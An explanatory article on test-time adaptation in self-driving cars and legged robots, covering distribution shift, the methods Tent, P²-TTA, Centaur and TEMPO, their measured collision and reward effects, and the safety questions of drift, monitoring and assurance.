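# Test-time adaptation in robots and autonomous vehicles: safety, monitoring and assurance

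## What is test-time adaptation, and why does it raise a safety question?

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a trained model keeps changing its own parameters while it is in use. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a neural network learns during training. The model adapts using only the data it is currently receiving, without labels (correct answers). The aim is to keep the model accurate when conditions differ from those in its training data. Researchers first tried the idea on image classifiers and have since applied it to cars and walking robots, where a mistake has physical consequences.

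A car in dense fog is a typical case. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested ST-P3, a driving model that turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds. They ran it on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, first with the original images and then with heavy artificial fog. The fog raised the collision rate of the planned paths from 1.61% to 5.38%. When the researchers let the model adjust some of its parameters as the foggy frames arrived, the rate fell to 3.15%, still about twice the clear-weather figure. The same fog raised the rate for UniAD, another driving model, only from 0.29% to 0.32%, so adaptation could recover little, and the rate afterwards was 0.31%. All these collisions are hypothetical, because the planned paths did not steer the recorded cars.

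Whatever its benefit, test-time adaptation raises a safety question because a model that has adapted to fog has different parameters from the one its developers tested.

### Distribution shift

Fog is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) survey more than 400 papers. They write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for the right answer, such as "pedestrian". A shift exists whenever the joint distribution in use, p(x_t, y_t), differs from the one in training, p(x_s, y_s). A joint distribution factors as either p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y), and Xiao and Snoek classify shifts by which factor changes.

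In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when fog greys out a pedestrian. In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change, as when a car trained on data from quiet suburbs drives into a city centre full of cyclists. In conditional shift, the classes keep their frequencies but look different. In concept shift, the same input now calls for a different answer, for instance because annotators have changed their rules. The large majority of TTA methods deal with covariate shift.

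A robot or vehicle can also undergo a change in its dynamics, which is how its next state depends on its current state and action. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, attached weight plates to two calves of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The ground looked unchanged, but the same motor commands now produced different steps. Wear can gradually change the inputs, by scratching a lens, or the dynamics, by weakening a motor. Alfarra and colleagues point out that such changes seldom occur one at a time in practice.

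### Learning without labels

A model can improve without being given the right answers, because unlabelled examples carry information about the conditions that it can use on the next case. Zhang (2020), in *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift*, gave an example from handwriting. A character might be a 2 with a loop or a double-storey "a". On its own, it looks more like a 2, but if the same writer's other 2s have no loops, it is more likely to be an "a". Zhang also listed cars in new weather and new places among the uses.

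Xiao and Snoek date the present field to about 2020 and to two pioneering works. In one of these, *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), Sun, Wang and colleagues gave an image classifier a second task that needs no human labels. The software rotates each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. Both tasks share the network's early layers. When a new picture arrives in use, the method takes ten gradient steps (small parameter changes in the direction that reduces an error) on the angle task, altering only the shared layers, and then classifies the picture. The hope is that layers that get better at judging the angle of a foggy picture also get better at recognising what is in it. Sun and colleagues proved that, for a simplified, convex model, this helps when the gradients of the two tasks are, roughly,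 correlated.

The standard version of the method discards the changed parameters after each picture, so every prediction starts from the source model, the model as its developers trained, tested and released it. An online version keeps the changes and adds one more update step for each picture. This version generally did better under shift, but it also allows drift, the gradual movement of an adapting model away from the tested source model.

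Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, dropped the second task. Test-time training needs a network that developers have prepared for it, whereas Tent takes a finished classifier and the incoming data and nothing else, a setting its inventors named fully test-time adaptation. It minimises the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, an even split gives an entropy of 0.69 and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06, so lower entropy means a more confident model. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions were, on the whole, more often correct. It is a proxy objective: a quantity that adaptation optimises in place of true performance because software can compute it without labels.

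A model can also lower its entropy by becoming more confident in wrong answers, so the proxy can improve when accuracy does not. In one of their own experiments, Wang and colleagues found that a network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers before Tent adapted it and 79.8% afterwards. In the extreme case, called collapse, an adapting model's outputs become nearly useless, for example because it assigns every input to the same class.

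### Four ways a released system can change

A machine can also adapt to new conditions while its weights stay fixed, by updating an internal state that tracks those conditions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, built such a controller for a four-legged robot of about 12 kg. One network sets the target positions of the joints 100 times a second. About ten times a second, another network turns the last half-second of movements and commands into eight numbers that summarise the conditions, and the first network takes these as extra input. The numbers can reflect a heavy load or a slippery floor because both make the legs move differently from what the controller commanded. The robot therefore walks differently under a load, although neither network's weights have changed since training in simulation. Its designers expected this to work only if the simulated situations, which included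 loads of up to 6 kg, covered what the robot would later encounter.

A network can also refresh its normalisation statistics. Many networks contain layers that subtract a mean μ from each internal signal, divide by a standard deviation σ, and then apply a learned scale γ and shift β:

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Normally, μ and σ come from the training data. Fog lowers the contrast of the images, which changes the internal signals, so the old values no longer fit. Recomputing μ and σ from the current images corrects some of this mismatch without using an objective or a gradient.

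On-board gradient updates go further, because the software adjusts the model's weights to improve a proxy objective. Tent combines this with refreshed statistics, but limits the gradient updates to the scale and shift parameters, γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the total. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small photographs with artificial corruptions, the error at the highest severity was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with refreshed statistics alone and 14.3% with Tent, so most of the gain came from the statistics. A vehicle cannot count on the same gain, because good statistics need a large and varied batch of images, and a camera on a moving car delivers near-copies of one scene. Other methods change far more than scales and shifts. Alfarra and colleagues updated the Go2's walking controller for four minutes on the robot itself, and its score for following speed commands rose from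 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150.

Finally, the manufacturer can leave the onboard weights unchanged, retrain the model centrally and send the whole fleet a software update. Central retraining can use labels, which improved accuracy more than adaptation did in *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An object detector trained on clear street scenes scored 56.1 out of 100 for accuracy on scenes with synthetic fog. It scored 57.6 after adapting to unlabelled foggy images, while a version trained on labelled fog scored 60.8, so adaptation achieved about a third of the improvement that labelled training did. However, adaptation can begin with the first foggy frame, whereas training on labelled fog has to wait until someone has collected and labelled the images.

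Test-time adaptation refers to refreshed statistics and on-board gradient updates, which are the main subject of what follows. A designer has to weigh these against two alternatives, internal state and central retraining. Designers can also combine the approaches. When Alfarra and colleagues added gradient updates to an RMA-type controller, it performed better than with its internal state alone.

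### The hazards of freezing and of adapting

A test result is evidence about one set of parameters in one range of conditions. A frozen model's parameters do not change in use, but conditions such as the weather may move outside the range tested. An adapting model changes its parameters to fit the new conditions, so it is no longer the same model that was tested.

An open investigation in the United States suggests that leaving a model alone between updates carries its own risk, and that an update may not remove it. In March 2026 the country's road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partially automated driving system (NHTSA, 2026). FSD allegedly fails to detect when reduced visibility has degraded its view, and fails to warn the driver appropriately. The file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.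 Tesla had already tried a central update, but the regulator's concern covers the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2026). According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for material on what its updates changed. The case does not involve test-time adaptation, and the regulator has not settled the cause.

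Adaptation also creates a hazard, because it can leave a vehicle running a model that nobody has tested. In the notation of *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025), developers test one source model, p_0, and adaptation then produces a sequence p_1, p_2, …, p_t, each shaped by the data that came before it. If two cars leave the factory with identical weights, drive through different weather and keep their updates, they end the week with different models, and nobody has tested either. Schirmer and colleagues add that adaptation failures are often silent. They regard TTA as a temporary measure that prolongs a model's useful life until its owner has to take it offline and retrain it.

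Updating very few parameters can change a model enough that the old tests may no longer be valid. When Fang and colleagues adapted about 1,180 of ST-P3's 10.8 million parameters, its collision rate in fog fell by two fifths. That update helped, but there is no reason to assume that a bad update of the same size would be harmless.

Designers can reduce the conflict by choosing one of the alternatives, but each has drawbacks. Engineers can test a controller with fixed weights and an internal state in advance across many simulated loads and floors, but those tests don't show how it will behave outside the simulated range. With central retraining, the manufacturer can test every new version before release, but in the meantime all the vehicles run the old version and share its faults. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction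 sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Engineers can at least look for a shared fault in one place, which they can't do when each car in a fleet adapts for itself.

Neither freezing a model nor adapting it is therefore the cautious choice by default. The figures above give some reason to adapt ST-P3 in fog, but hardly any to adapt UniAD.

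### What a body adds

A bad update to a photo-sorting program produces some wrong labels, and its operator can switch it off while someone investigates. In a robot or a vehicle, the error has physical effects immediately. Fang and colleagues warn that an update that makes a driving model's perception more confident can still make its planned path worse, because planning depends on perception. Kumar and colleagues trained their controller entirely in simulation, partly because a robot without experience of rocky ground would fall often and damage itself, so collecting even three to five minutes of walking data might be impractical.

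The actions of a robot or vehicle also affect its next inputs, whereas a photo classifier receives the same pictures whatever it answers. A poor update can make a walking robot stumble, which produces unusual sensor readings that the next update then learns from. Experiments on recorded drives leave out this feedback loop because the model's outputs can't change the car's recorded route.

Consecutive video frames are also correlated, so one second of video from an empty road gives a model little more information than a single frame. Alfarra and colleagues note that a lone robot gets only a narrow view of the conditions it has to adapt to. An update may therefore fit the model to a particular stretch of road instead of to the weather. Early benchmarks avoided this problem. Sun and colleagues, for example, always shuffled their test images before online adaptation, but a car has to process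 images in the order they arrive.

A robot or vehicle may also have no safe moment to pause. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, and a walking robot that stops responding in mid-stride may fall over. The controller has to keep acting while the software computes an update and a person or another system checks it.

### Limits, monitors and fallbacks

In safety engineering, a system's operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its designers intend it to operate. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. because their cameras have trouble with low-contrast animals on dark roads. Narrowing the ODD this way is an alternative to adaptation, but it shortens the hours of service.

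A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a change of mode. Tesla's degradation detection is an example, and NHTSA is investigating its alleged failure. A safe fallback is a simple, tested behaviour, such as a controlled stop, for times when normal operation is no longer trustworthy. An adapting system also needs a trigger, which is a rule for when adaptation starts or stops, and rollback, which restores earlier saved parameters after a harmful update.

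A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the evidence for a frozen model can come from testing the same parameters that will control the machine, but when a model adapts during use, the argument has to cover parameters that adaptation has not yet produced.

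## How do driving models adapt on the road, and how much does it help?

Methods for adapting a driving model differ in which parameters they change and which proxy objective guides the change. Many change only the normalisation layers. Their objectives vary much more, and experiments suggest that the choice of objective can determine whether adaptation reduces or increases collisions.

### Normalisation layers and the entropy update

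Normalisation layers standardise a network's internal signals with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then apply a learned scale γ and shift β. Batch normalisation computes μ and σ from many images at once, so refreshing them works poorly in a car. Many recent driving models are built on transformers, a type of network that uses layer normalisation, which computes μ and σ from a single input. These layers already use statistics from the current frame, so adaptation has to adjust γ and β instead.

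Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, is the basic recipe for doing this. It freezes all the other parameters and repeats four steps:

1. The network predicts class probabilities for the incoming batch of images.
2. The software computes the entropy of each prediction and takes the average, H.
3. It calculates how H would respond to a small change in each scale and shift, and moves each of them a little way downhill: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.
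4. It keeps the new values and continues with the next batch.

The model makes its predictions for each batch before updating, so the update improves only the predictions for later batches. Updates continue for as long as data arrive. Wang and colleagues did not change the other weights because, once a model is in use without its training data, those weights are the only record of what it learned.

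A case with two classes shows what a step does. Let p be the probability that an object is a pedestrian, and let z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when p is above one half. The entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and its slope is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

Reducing entropy raises z when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative. A probability of 0.6 goes up and a probability of 0.4 goes down, whatever the object really is. If Tent adjusted each prediction separately, it would only make every answer more confident. But all the predictions share the same γ and β, so a single update applies to the whole batch. Entropy changes fastest with z when the model is about 82% sure, so fairly confident predictions tend to influence the update most, and the doubtful ones shift with them. That helps if the fairly confident predictions are mostly right. EATA, a later method, updates the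 model only on predictions whose entropy is below a threshold, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023).

### Object detection

A car's perception system has to locate objects as well as name them, and entropy is a poor measure of how well it locates them. In *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that a detector proposes many candidate boxes for each scene, so raising its confidence also raises the scores of bad boxes. The position of a box is a plain number, not a probability, so it has no entropy to minimise.

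One study tested the adaptation method Tent on BEVFormer, a detector that combines several cameras into a bird's-eye view, using one frame at a time. In artificial low light, BEVFormer scored 0.321 without adaptation on the nuScenes detection scale, where 1 is perfect. Tent lowered the score to 0.207, while the study's own method, LearnableBN, raised it from 0.321 to 0.367.

LearnableBN leaves γ and β alone and learns how far each layer should trust the current frame. It mixes the stored mean with the mean of the new image,

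μ = (1 − φ)μ_stored + φμ_new,

and does the same for the variance. Each layer has its own φ, which starts close to zero. The objective adds a geometric term to entropy: when two candidate boxes overlap enough to suggest that they mark the same object, the update pulls them closer together. The software also adapts at two learning rates and filters out frames on which the two resulting predictions disagree.

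The gains were uneven. The score rose only from 0.480 to 0.482 in fog, and it fell from 0.491 to 0.484 under changed brightness. Tent's effect also varied between detectors. Under motion blur, it raised Sparse4D's score from 0.356 to 0.391 but made BEVFormer worse at every severity. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will help another, even under the same corruption.

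### Adapting the planner

A better detection score does not guarantee better driving, so some researchers base the adaptation objective on the planned path instead. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) adapts Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores 8,192 stored trajectories and picks the best. Plain entropy over these trajectories would be a poor measure of uncertainty because many are nearly identical. Driving straight on, for example, would look uncertain simply because the list contains many similar straight paths.

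Centaur samples 100 trajectories and sorts them into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right. It adds up the scores in each direction, rescales the five totals to sum to one, and computes their entropy. The entropy is high when, for example, turning slightly left and carrying straight on have similar totals. Centaur then averages the entropy's gradients from the last four frames and takes a single gradient step, changing only the part of the network that scores trajectories.

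Sima and colleagues tested Centaur on NAVSIM, a benchmark that takes scenes from recorded drives and simulates each plan for four seconds. Its score, out of 100, combines collisions, near-collisions, staying on the drivable area, comfort and progress. Centaur raised the score from 90.3 to 92.6, and the human drivers' paths scored 94.8. A conventional fallback that replaced uncertain plans with preset cautious ones did well on safety but scored only about 65 because the car made hardly any progress.

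On 229 difficult frames the score rose more, from 56.5 to 74.1. However, on the 11 of those frames that involved yielding, for example to pedestrians, it fell from 71.6 to 59.3. Eleven frames are too few to establish a pattern, but a mistake in yielding could be fatal. The method also has little effect when the model is confident in a wrong plan, and Sima and colleagues show a frame in which the update failed to overturn one.

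Jin, Qian and colleagues (2025) objected in *EvoPSF* that minimising planning entropy may reinforce wrong decisions. They applied an entropy objective of their own to SparseDrive, a different planner, and ran six tests: ordinary nuScenes data, transfers in both directions between Boston and Singapore, and artificial rain, fog and snow. Trajectory error and collisions increased in all six. In fog, the collision rate rose from 0.763% to 0.820%.

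These conflicting results show that low planning entropy is not a general sign of safe driving. Centaur's result could still hold for its own setup, which uses a different planner, Hydra-MDP, and groups trajectories by direction. Hydra-MDP learned its scores from explicit measures such as collisions and leaving the road, so its confidence may be a better guide than SparseDrive's.

In EvoPSF, entropy decides only whether to update. The objective itself compares the model's forecasts with what its cameras detect a moment later. The software selects the 35 objects to which the planner gives most weight, and for each one computes

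|x_predicted − x_observed| + |y_predicted − y_observed|,

where x and y are the object's position in the next frame. A pedestrian who steps forward after the model predicted no movement produces an error, and the update reduces errors of that sort.

The collision rate fell only slightly, from 0.20% to 0.18% for a model trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, from 0.38% to 0.34% in the other direction, and from 0.763% to 0.749% in fog. The method depends heavily on the quality of the observations, and it normally ignores detections with a confidence below 0.5. When Jin and colleagues removed that filter, the collision rate in one test rose from 0.177% to 0.548% because the model then corrected its forecasts against unreliable detections.

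### P²-TTA

The fog results for ST-P3 and UniAD in the previous section came from P²-TTA (perception–planning test-time adaptation), the method of Fang and colleagues. Its objective has two parts:

L = L_perception + λL_motion,

with the weight λ normally set to 1. The perception part is the average entropy of the model's perception outputs, such as the probability that a detected object is a car. The motion part is

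L_motion = ‖p_planned − p_observed‖²,

the squared distance between the position that the model planned for the present moment and the position that the car has actually reached. Suppose that the plan from the previous frame put the car 5.0 metres ahead by now, and it is really 4.6 metres ahead and 0.3 metres to the left. The loss is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. The software runs the previous frame through the network again with the current parameters, so the gradient indicates which changes to γ and β would have made that plan more accurate.

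Single frames give noisy gradients, and P²-TTA steadies them with teacher–student averaging. The student is the set of parameters in use, θ. The teacher, θ*, is a running average of it:

θ*_t = 0.8 θ*_{t−1} + 0.2 θ_t.

The teacher is a moving average of the student's parameters, and about half of that average comes from the latest three frames. This method uses the teacher to limit each update, whereas some others use the teacher's predictions as targets for the student. The software clips every proposed parameter to within 0.005 of the teacher's value and discards any update that fails to reduce the motion error. Because the teacher follows the student, clipping slows drift but does not limit how far the model can eventually move from the source model.

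In the main experiment, Fang and colleagues added severe random noise to the camera images in nuScenes and measured how much of the damage adaptation repaired. The recovery rate is

(noisy − adapted) / (noisy − clean),

so 100% would mean full repair. For UniAD, noise raised the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%, an increase of 0.66 percentage points. Adaptation brought it down to 0.72%, a reduction of 0.23 points, and 0.23/0.66 is about 35%. Out of 10,000 planned paths, about 29 would hit something with clean images, 95 with noisy images and 72 after adaptation. The adapted model is better than the frozen one under noise but still has about two and a half times its clear-image collision rate.

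| Model | Collision rate in % (clean / noisy / adapted) | Recovered | Trajectory error in metres (clean / noisy / adapted) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61 / 5.13 / 4.03 | 31.3% | 3.28 / 5.29 / 4.60 | 34.3% |
| UniAD | 0.29 / 0.95 / 0.72 | 34.8% | 0.94 / 1.38 / 1.25 | 29.5% |
| DistillDrive | 0.07 / 0.31 / 0.28 | 12.5% | 0.58 / 0.80 / 0.76 | 18.2% |
| SparseDrive | 0.30 / 1.30 / 0.85 | 45.5% | 1.13 / 1.50 / 1.40 | 26.5% |
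| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 / 0.29 / 0.23 | 28.6% | 0.57 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 15.0% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18 / 0.25 / 0.23 | 27.3% | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.63 | 94.8% |

On average across the six models, adaptation recovered 36.4% of the lost trajectory accuracy and removed 30.0% of the added collisions. The accuracy average falls to 24.7% when excluding CoIRL-AD, which recovered nearly all of a loss of only 2 centimetres. Without adaptation, CoIRL-AD had a collision rate of 0.25% under noise, about a third of UniAD's rate after adaptation, so choosing a noise-tolerant model can matter more than adapting a less tolerant one.

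P²-TTA also helped when the shift was a change of city, with no artificial corruption. Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive only on drives from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. Adaptation lowered the collision rate in all three, from 0.45% to 0.25% in the best case and from 0.51% to 0.47% in the district with the smallest relative gain. On ordinary clean images, it slightly reduced both errors on average.

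### Testing each objective separately

Fang and colleagues also tested each half of the objective alone, with and without the stabilising measures (the teacher, clipping and rejected updates). The table gives recovery rates for UniAD under severe noise, with trajectory error before the slash and collisions after it.

| Objective | Without stabilisation | With stabilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception entropy alone | 11.4% / 4.5% | 1.4% / 18.9% |
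| Motion consistency alone | 13.6% / 4.5% | 20.2% / −6.3% |
| Both | 13.6% / 21.2% | 29.5% / 34.8% |

With stabilisation on, the motion-consistency objective alone reduced trajectory error by a fifth but raised the collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%. That increase is small and was measured in a single model, and the same objective slightly reduced collisions without stabilisation, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

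Trajectory accuracy and collisions could still plausibly diverge, because the motion objective compares the car's planned position with its real one and contains no information about other road users. A path can move closer to the recorded one on average and still pass nearer to a cyclist. The stabilising rule also accepts an update only if it improves motion consistency, so it pushes the model harder towards that one proxy. Perception entropy showed the opposite pattern, with fewer collisions and almost no gain in trajectory accuracy.

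Optimizing a proxy objective can improve one aspect of driving while worsening another, and an engineer who monitors only the proxy will not notice. Combining two proxies helped here because each covered part of what the other missed. The problem remains, though, since neither measures collisions directly.

Older methods also improved when they used P²-TTA's joint objective instead of minimising perception entropy alone. On UniAD, the share of added collisions that Tent prevented rose from 1.5% to 10.5%. EATA's share rose from 16.7% to 31.8%, close to P²-TTA's 34.8%. Most of P²-TTA's advantage over EATA in avoiding collisions therefore came from the objective rather than the new stabilising mechanisms.

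The motion signal is weak when the car's position is uncertain. Fang and colleagues added motion blur and errors to UniAD's position and heading. With position errors of about 1 metre, adaptation still recovered 57.5% of the lost trajectory accuracy. At 2 metres it recovered 3.9%, and at 4 metres it recovered nothing. Satellite positioning can be this poor between tall buildings, so a car would need another source of position there.

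### The limits of recorded drives

Nearly all of these results come from open-loop evaluation, in which a model plans a path for each recorded frame but never steers the car. Trajectory error measures how far the planned path is from the one the human driver took. If the driver overtook a parked van and the model planned to wait behind it, the model gets a large error for a safe decision. Small mistakes also can't build up. A plan that drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb adds little error, because the model plans the next frame from the driver's actual position.

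Open-loop testing may overstate the benefit of P²-TTA in particular. In these tests, a human driver chose the position the car reached, so the method's motion objective carries information about good driving. In a car that steers itself, the observed position would largely reflect the model's own earlier plan. If the car carried out a bad plan accurately, the model would have almost no error to learn from.

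NAVSIM simulates each plan for a few seconds, but the other road users do not react to it. P²-TTA recovered an average of 9.3% of the lost score there across seven planners. One planner had lost only one point and recovered 30% of it, and without that planner the average is about 6%. The method could update only once per scene, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

In a closed-loop test, the model steers a simulated car, and its actions affect what it encounters next. Fang and colleagues ran five models on ten routes each in Bench2Drive, a driving simulator benchmark. Noise raised the number of runs with a collision from 18 to 33 out of 50, and adaptation lowered it to 28. Adaptation also improved the combined driving score for every model. However, SparseDriveV2 still collided on eight of its ten routes, the same number as without adaptation, compared with two on clean images.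 The researchers reported the best configuration where they had tried several, so these figures are probably optimistic. They are still the most relevant evidence on P²-TTA, though they come from only 50 simulated runs per condition.

The experiments were also short. On nuScenes, P²-TTA restored the model's original parameters after each scene, which lasts about 20 seconds. With UniAD, it recovered none of the lost accuracy in the first five frames, 17% in the next five and 27% by frames 31 to 35. A longer drive might bring larger gains, but it would also give errors more time to accumulate, and the experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

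Most of the bad weather and sensor faults were artificial too. Software can add fog to an image at a chosen strength, which makes comparisons fair, but real fog also wets the lens, scatters light from headlights and changes how other people drive.

### On-board computers and real roads

Adaptation with P²-TTA took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame, ranging from 8 for CoIRL-AD to 47 for UniAD. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 47 milliseconds. Individual frames varied widely around these averages, and a vehicle has to meet its deadline even on the slowest frame. Fang and colleagues measured these times on NVIDIA A800s, and Sima and colleagues used an A100, both of which are data-centre processors. On the A100, Hydra-MDP took 244 milliseconds per frame without adaptation and about 312 with a close variant of Centaur. Sima and colleagues suggest running the gradient calculation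 in parallel on separate hardware.

Small on-board computers have much less time and memory to spare for adaptation. *Tempora* (2026) measured adaptation time for image classifiers. Gradient-based methods such as Tent took roughly one to three times as long as the prediction itself on a graphics processor, and about three to six times as long on a Raspberry Pi 5. Memory can be a harder limit than time, because computing a gradient requires storing the signals from every layer. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026), Tent ran out of memory on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. A second attempt with a smaller batch forced the whole board to restart, which in a moving vehicle would be worse than a poor update.

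*EmbodiTTA* (2025) fits within the limits of the same board by using a small batch for gradient updates and a larger one only to refresh statistics, which needs no gradient. Cars can carry more powerful computers, but those computers also have to run the rest of the driving software.

A search for road trials found none in which a driving planner changed its own weights. The nearest case is *MosaicIMU* (2026), in which a four-wheeled vehicle drove on campus roads while an on-board Jetson AGX Orin updated part of a neural network. That network estimates the vehicle's motion from inertial sensors and does not decide where to go. A separate tracking system also supplied the correct velocities during adaptation, which are a much better training signal than entropy. *AdaptAV* (2026) automates central retraining by having a small prototype vehicle upload video to a cloud server, where a larger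 model guides the retraining of the on-board one.

A brief search also found no manufacturer's statement that its cars adapt their models' weights on board. Tesla promises improvement through "future software updates" on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page. According to AIwire (2023), Tesla at the time produced such updates by collecting images from its fleet, training the model centrally and sending the trained model to the cars.

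## How do robot controllers adapt while they move, and how much does it help?

Researchers have tested driving planners that adapt mainly on recordings and in simulators. With walking robots and drones, they have also updated controllers' weights on real machines, where a bad update can cause a fall or a crash. Other researchers keep the weights fixed and have the controller use its recent movements to infer what has changed. Both approaches have worked on hardware, but developers have to test very different things for each.

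### Policies, rewards and critics

A robot's policy is the network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries actions and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the robot behaves well. For example, a walking robot's reward might rise as its speed gets closer to the commanded speed.

Many training methods also produce a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a after observation o:

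Q(o, a) = expected value of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

Here r_0 is the immediate reward, r_1 the next one, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

A simulator can calculate rewards exactly because it tracks the robot's true speed, but a real robot often lacks that information. The Go2, for example, does not report its own speed, so Alfarra and colleagues estimated it with a filter that uses foot-force sensors. A controller that learns during use therefore needs a proxy objective in place of the training reward.

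### Inferring the conditions with fixed weights

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a 2021 controller, avoids the problem by doing all its learning in simulation. Kumar and colleagues trained it in two stages. In the first, the simulator supplied 17 true values, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor. An encoder compressed these into eight numbers, called z, and the policy learned to walk with z as an extra input.

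A real robot does not have the 17 values, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate z from recent movements. Training minimised ‖ẑ − z‖², the squared difference between the estimate ẑ and the encoder's output z. The researchers used this network's estimates to control the simulated robot from the start, while they were still poor, so that the training data would include stumbles as well as good walking.

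In simulated tests with conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs. The rate was 52.1% without the estimating network and 76.2% when the policy received the true z, so errors in the estimate lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points. On hardware, the robot crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%. It also carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with loads of at most 6 kg. Most indoor tests had only five trials, and the robot sometimes fell when it dropped suddenly on stairs or caught several legs on rocks.

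A later drone controller needs no separate estimating network. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), then trained one small network to imitate them all. Its hidden layer carries information over time, so the network can respond to how the drone has just moved. The network has 2,084 fixed parameters and flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg.

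### How TEMPO changes a walking policy

TEMPO, the method of Alfarra and colleagues, changes the policy's weights while the robot walks. Developers normally discard the critic after training, but TEMPO keeps it on board, frozen, as a stand-in for the reward. The software repeats four steps:

1. The policy receives an observation and chooses an action, which the robot carries out.
2. The critic estimates the value of that action, and the software gives the observation a difficulty score, S = 1/(Q + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. A low predicted value produces a high score.
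3. A memory stores up to about 16,000 observations. Once it is full, a new observation replaces the lowest-scoring one if its own score is higher.
4. Every 128 control steps, the software draws about 2,000 observations from the memory, favouring the difficult ones, and makes one small change to all the policy's weights.

The memory compensates for the correlation between consecutive observations. Without it, a robot that slips twice a minute would adapt almost entirely to the easy strides in between. However, the scoring formula assumes that predicted values stay positive, because a state with a negative value would get a negative score and drop out of the memory.

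Each update reduces the loss

L(θ) = −(1/B) Σ_i [Q(o_i, a_i) + λH(Z(o_i, a_i))], with a_i = π_θ(o_i),

where π_θ is the policy with weights θ and B is the number of observations drawn. The critic outputs a probability distribution Z over possible values. Q is the mean of that distribution and H is its entropy. The constant λ is 0.5.

Suppose one action has a predicted value of 10.0 and an entropy of 1.0, and another has a predicted value of 9.9 and an entropy of 1.4. With entropy weighted by 0.5, their totals are 10.5 and 10.6, so the update favours the action with the lower predicted value.

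Alfarra and colleagues added the entropy term because the critic is unreliable under shift. The critic was trained on an unloaded robot on flat ground, so Q predicts the reward an action would have earned in those conditions. With a weight on one calf, the same command swings the leg differently and has different consequences. Optimisation can make the problem worse because the update favours actions with high predicted values, including actions whose value the critic overestimates.

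The entropy term discourages updates that rely on a few overconfident estimates. It is not clearly cautious, though, since high entropy may also mean that training included few similar actions. The evidence for the term comes from simulation, where it raised rewards. With 7.5 kg on the Go2's torso, maximising Q alone raised the reward from 12.7 to 15.4, and adding the entropy term raised it to 17.0. The complete method reached 17.6.

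### Results in simulation

Alfarra and colleagues tested four shifts: a slippery floor, rocky ground, a weight on one calf and a weight on the torso. They used two four-legged robots, the Go1 and Go2, and a humanoid, the G1. The table shows the reward each version earned in some of the harder cases. "Critic only" maximises Q without the entropy term or the difficulty scores.

| Robot and conditions | Frozen | Critic only | TEMPO |
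|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, 5 kg on calf | 13.0 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Go2, 7.5 kg on torso | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| Go2, rocks up to 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Go2, 2 kg on calf and slippery floor | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Go1, 10 kg on torso | 6.8 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| G1, 5 kg on torso | 10.0 | 17.4 | 18.5 |

On flat ground with no added weight, the Go2 had a reward of 25.6. TEMPO therefore recovered about a quarter of the lost reward with 5 kg on the calf or on the roughest ground, and just under half in the milder case of 5 kg on the torso. The adapted robot still walked much worse than an unloaded one.

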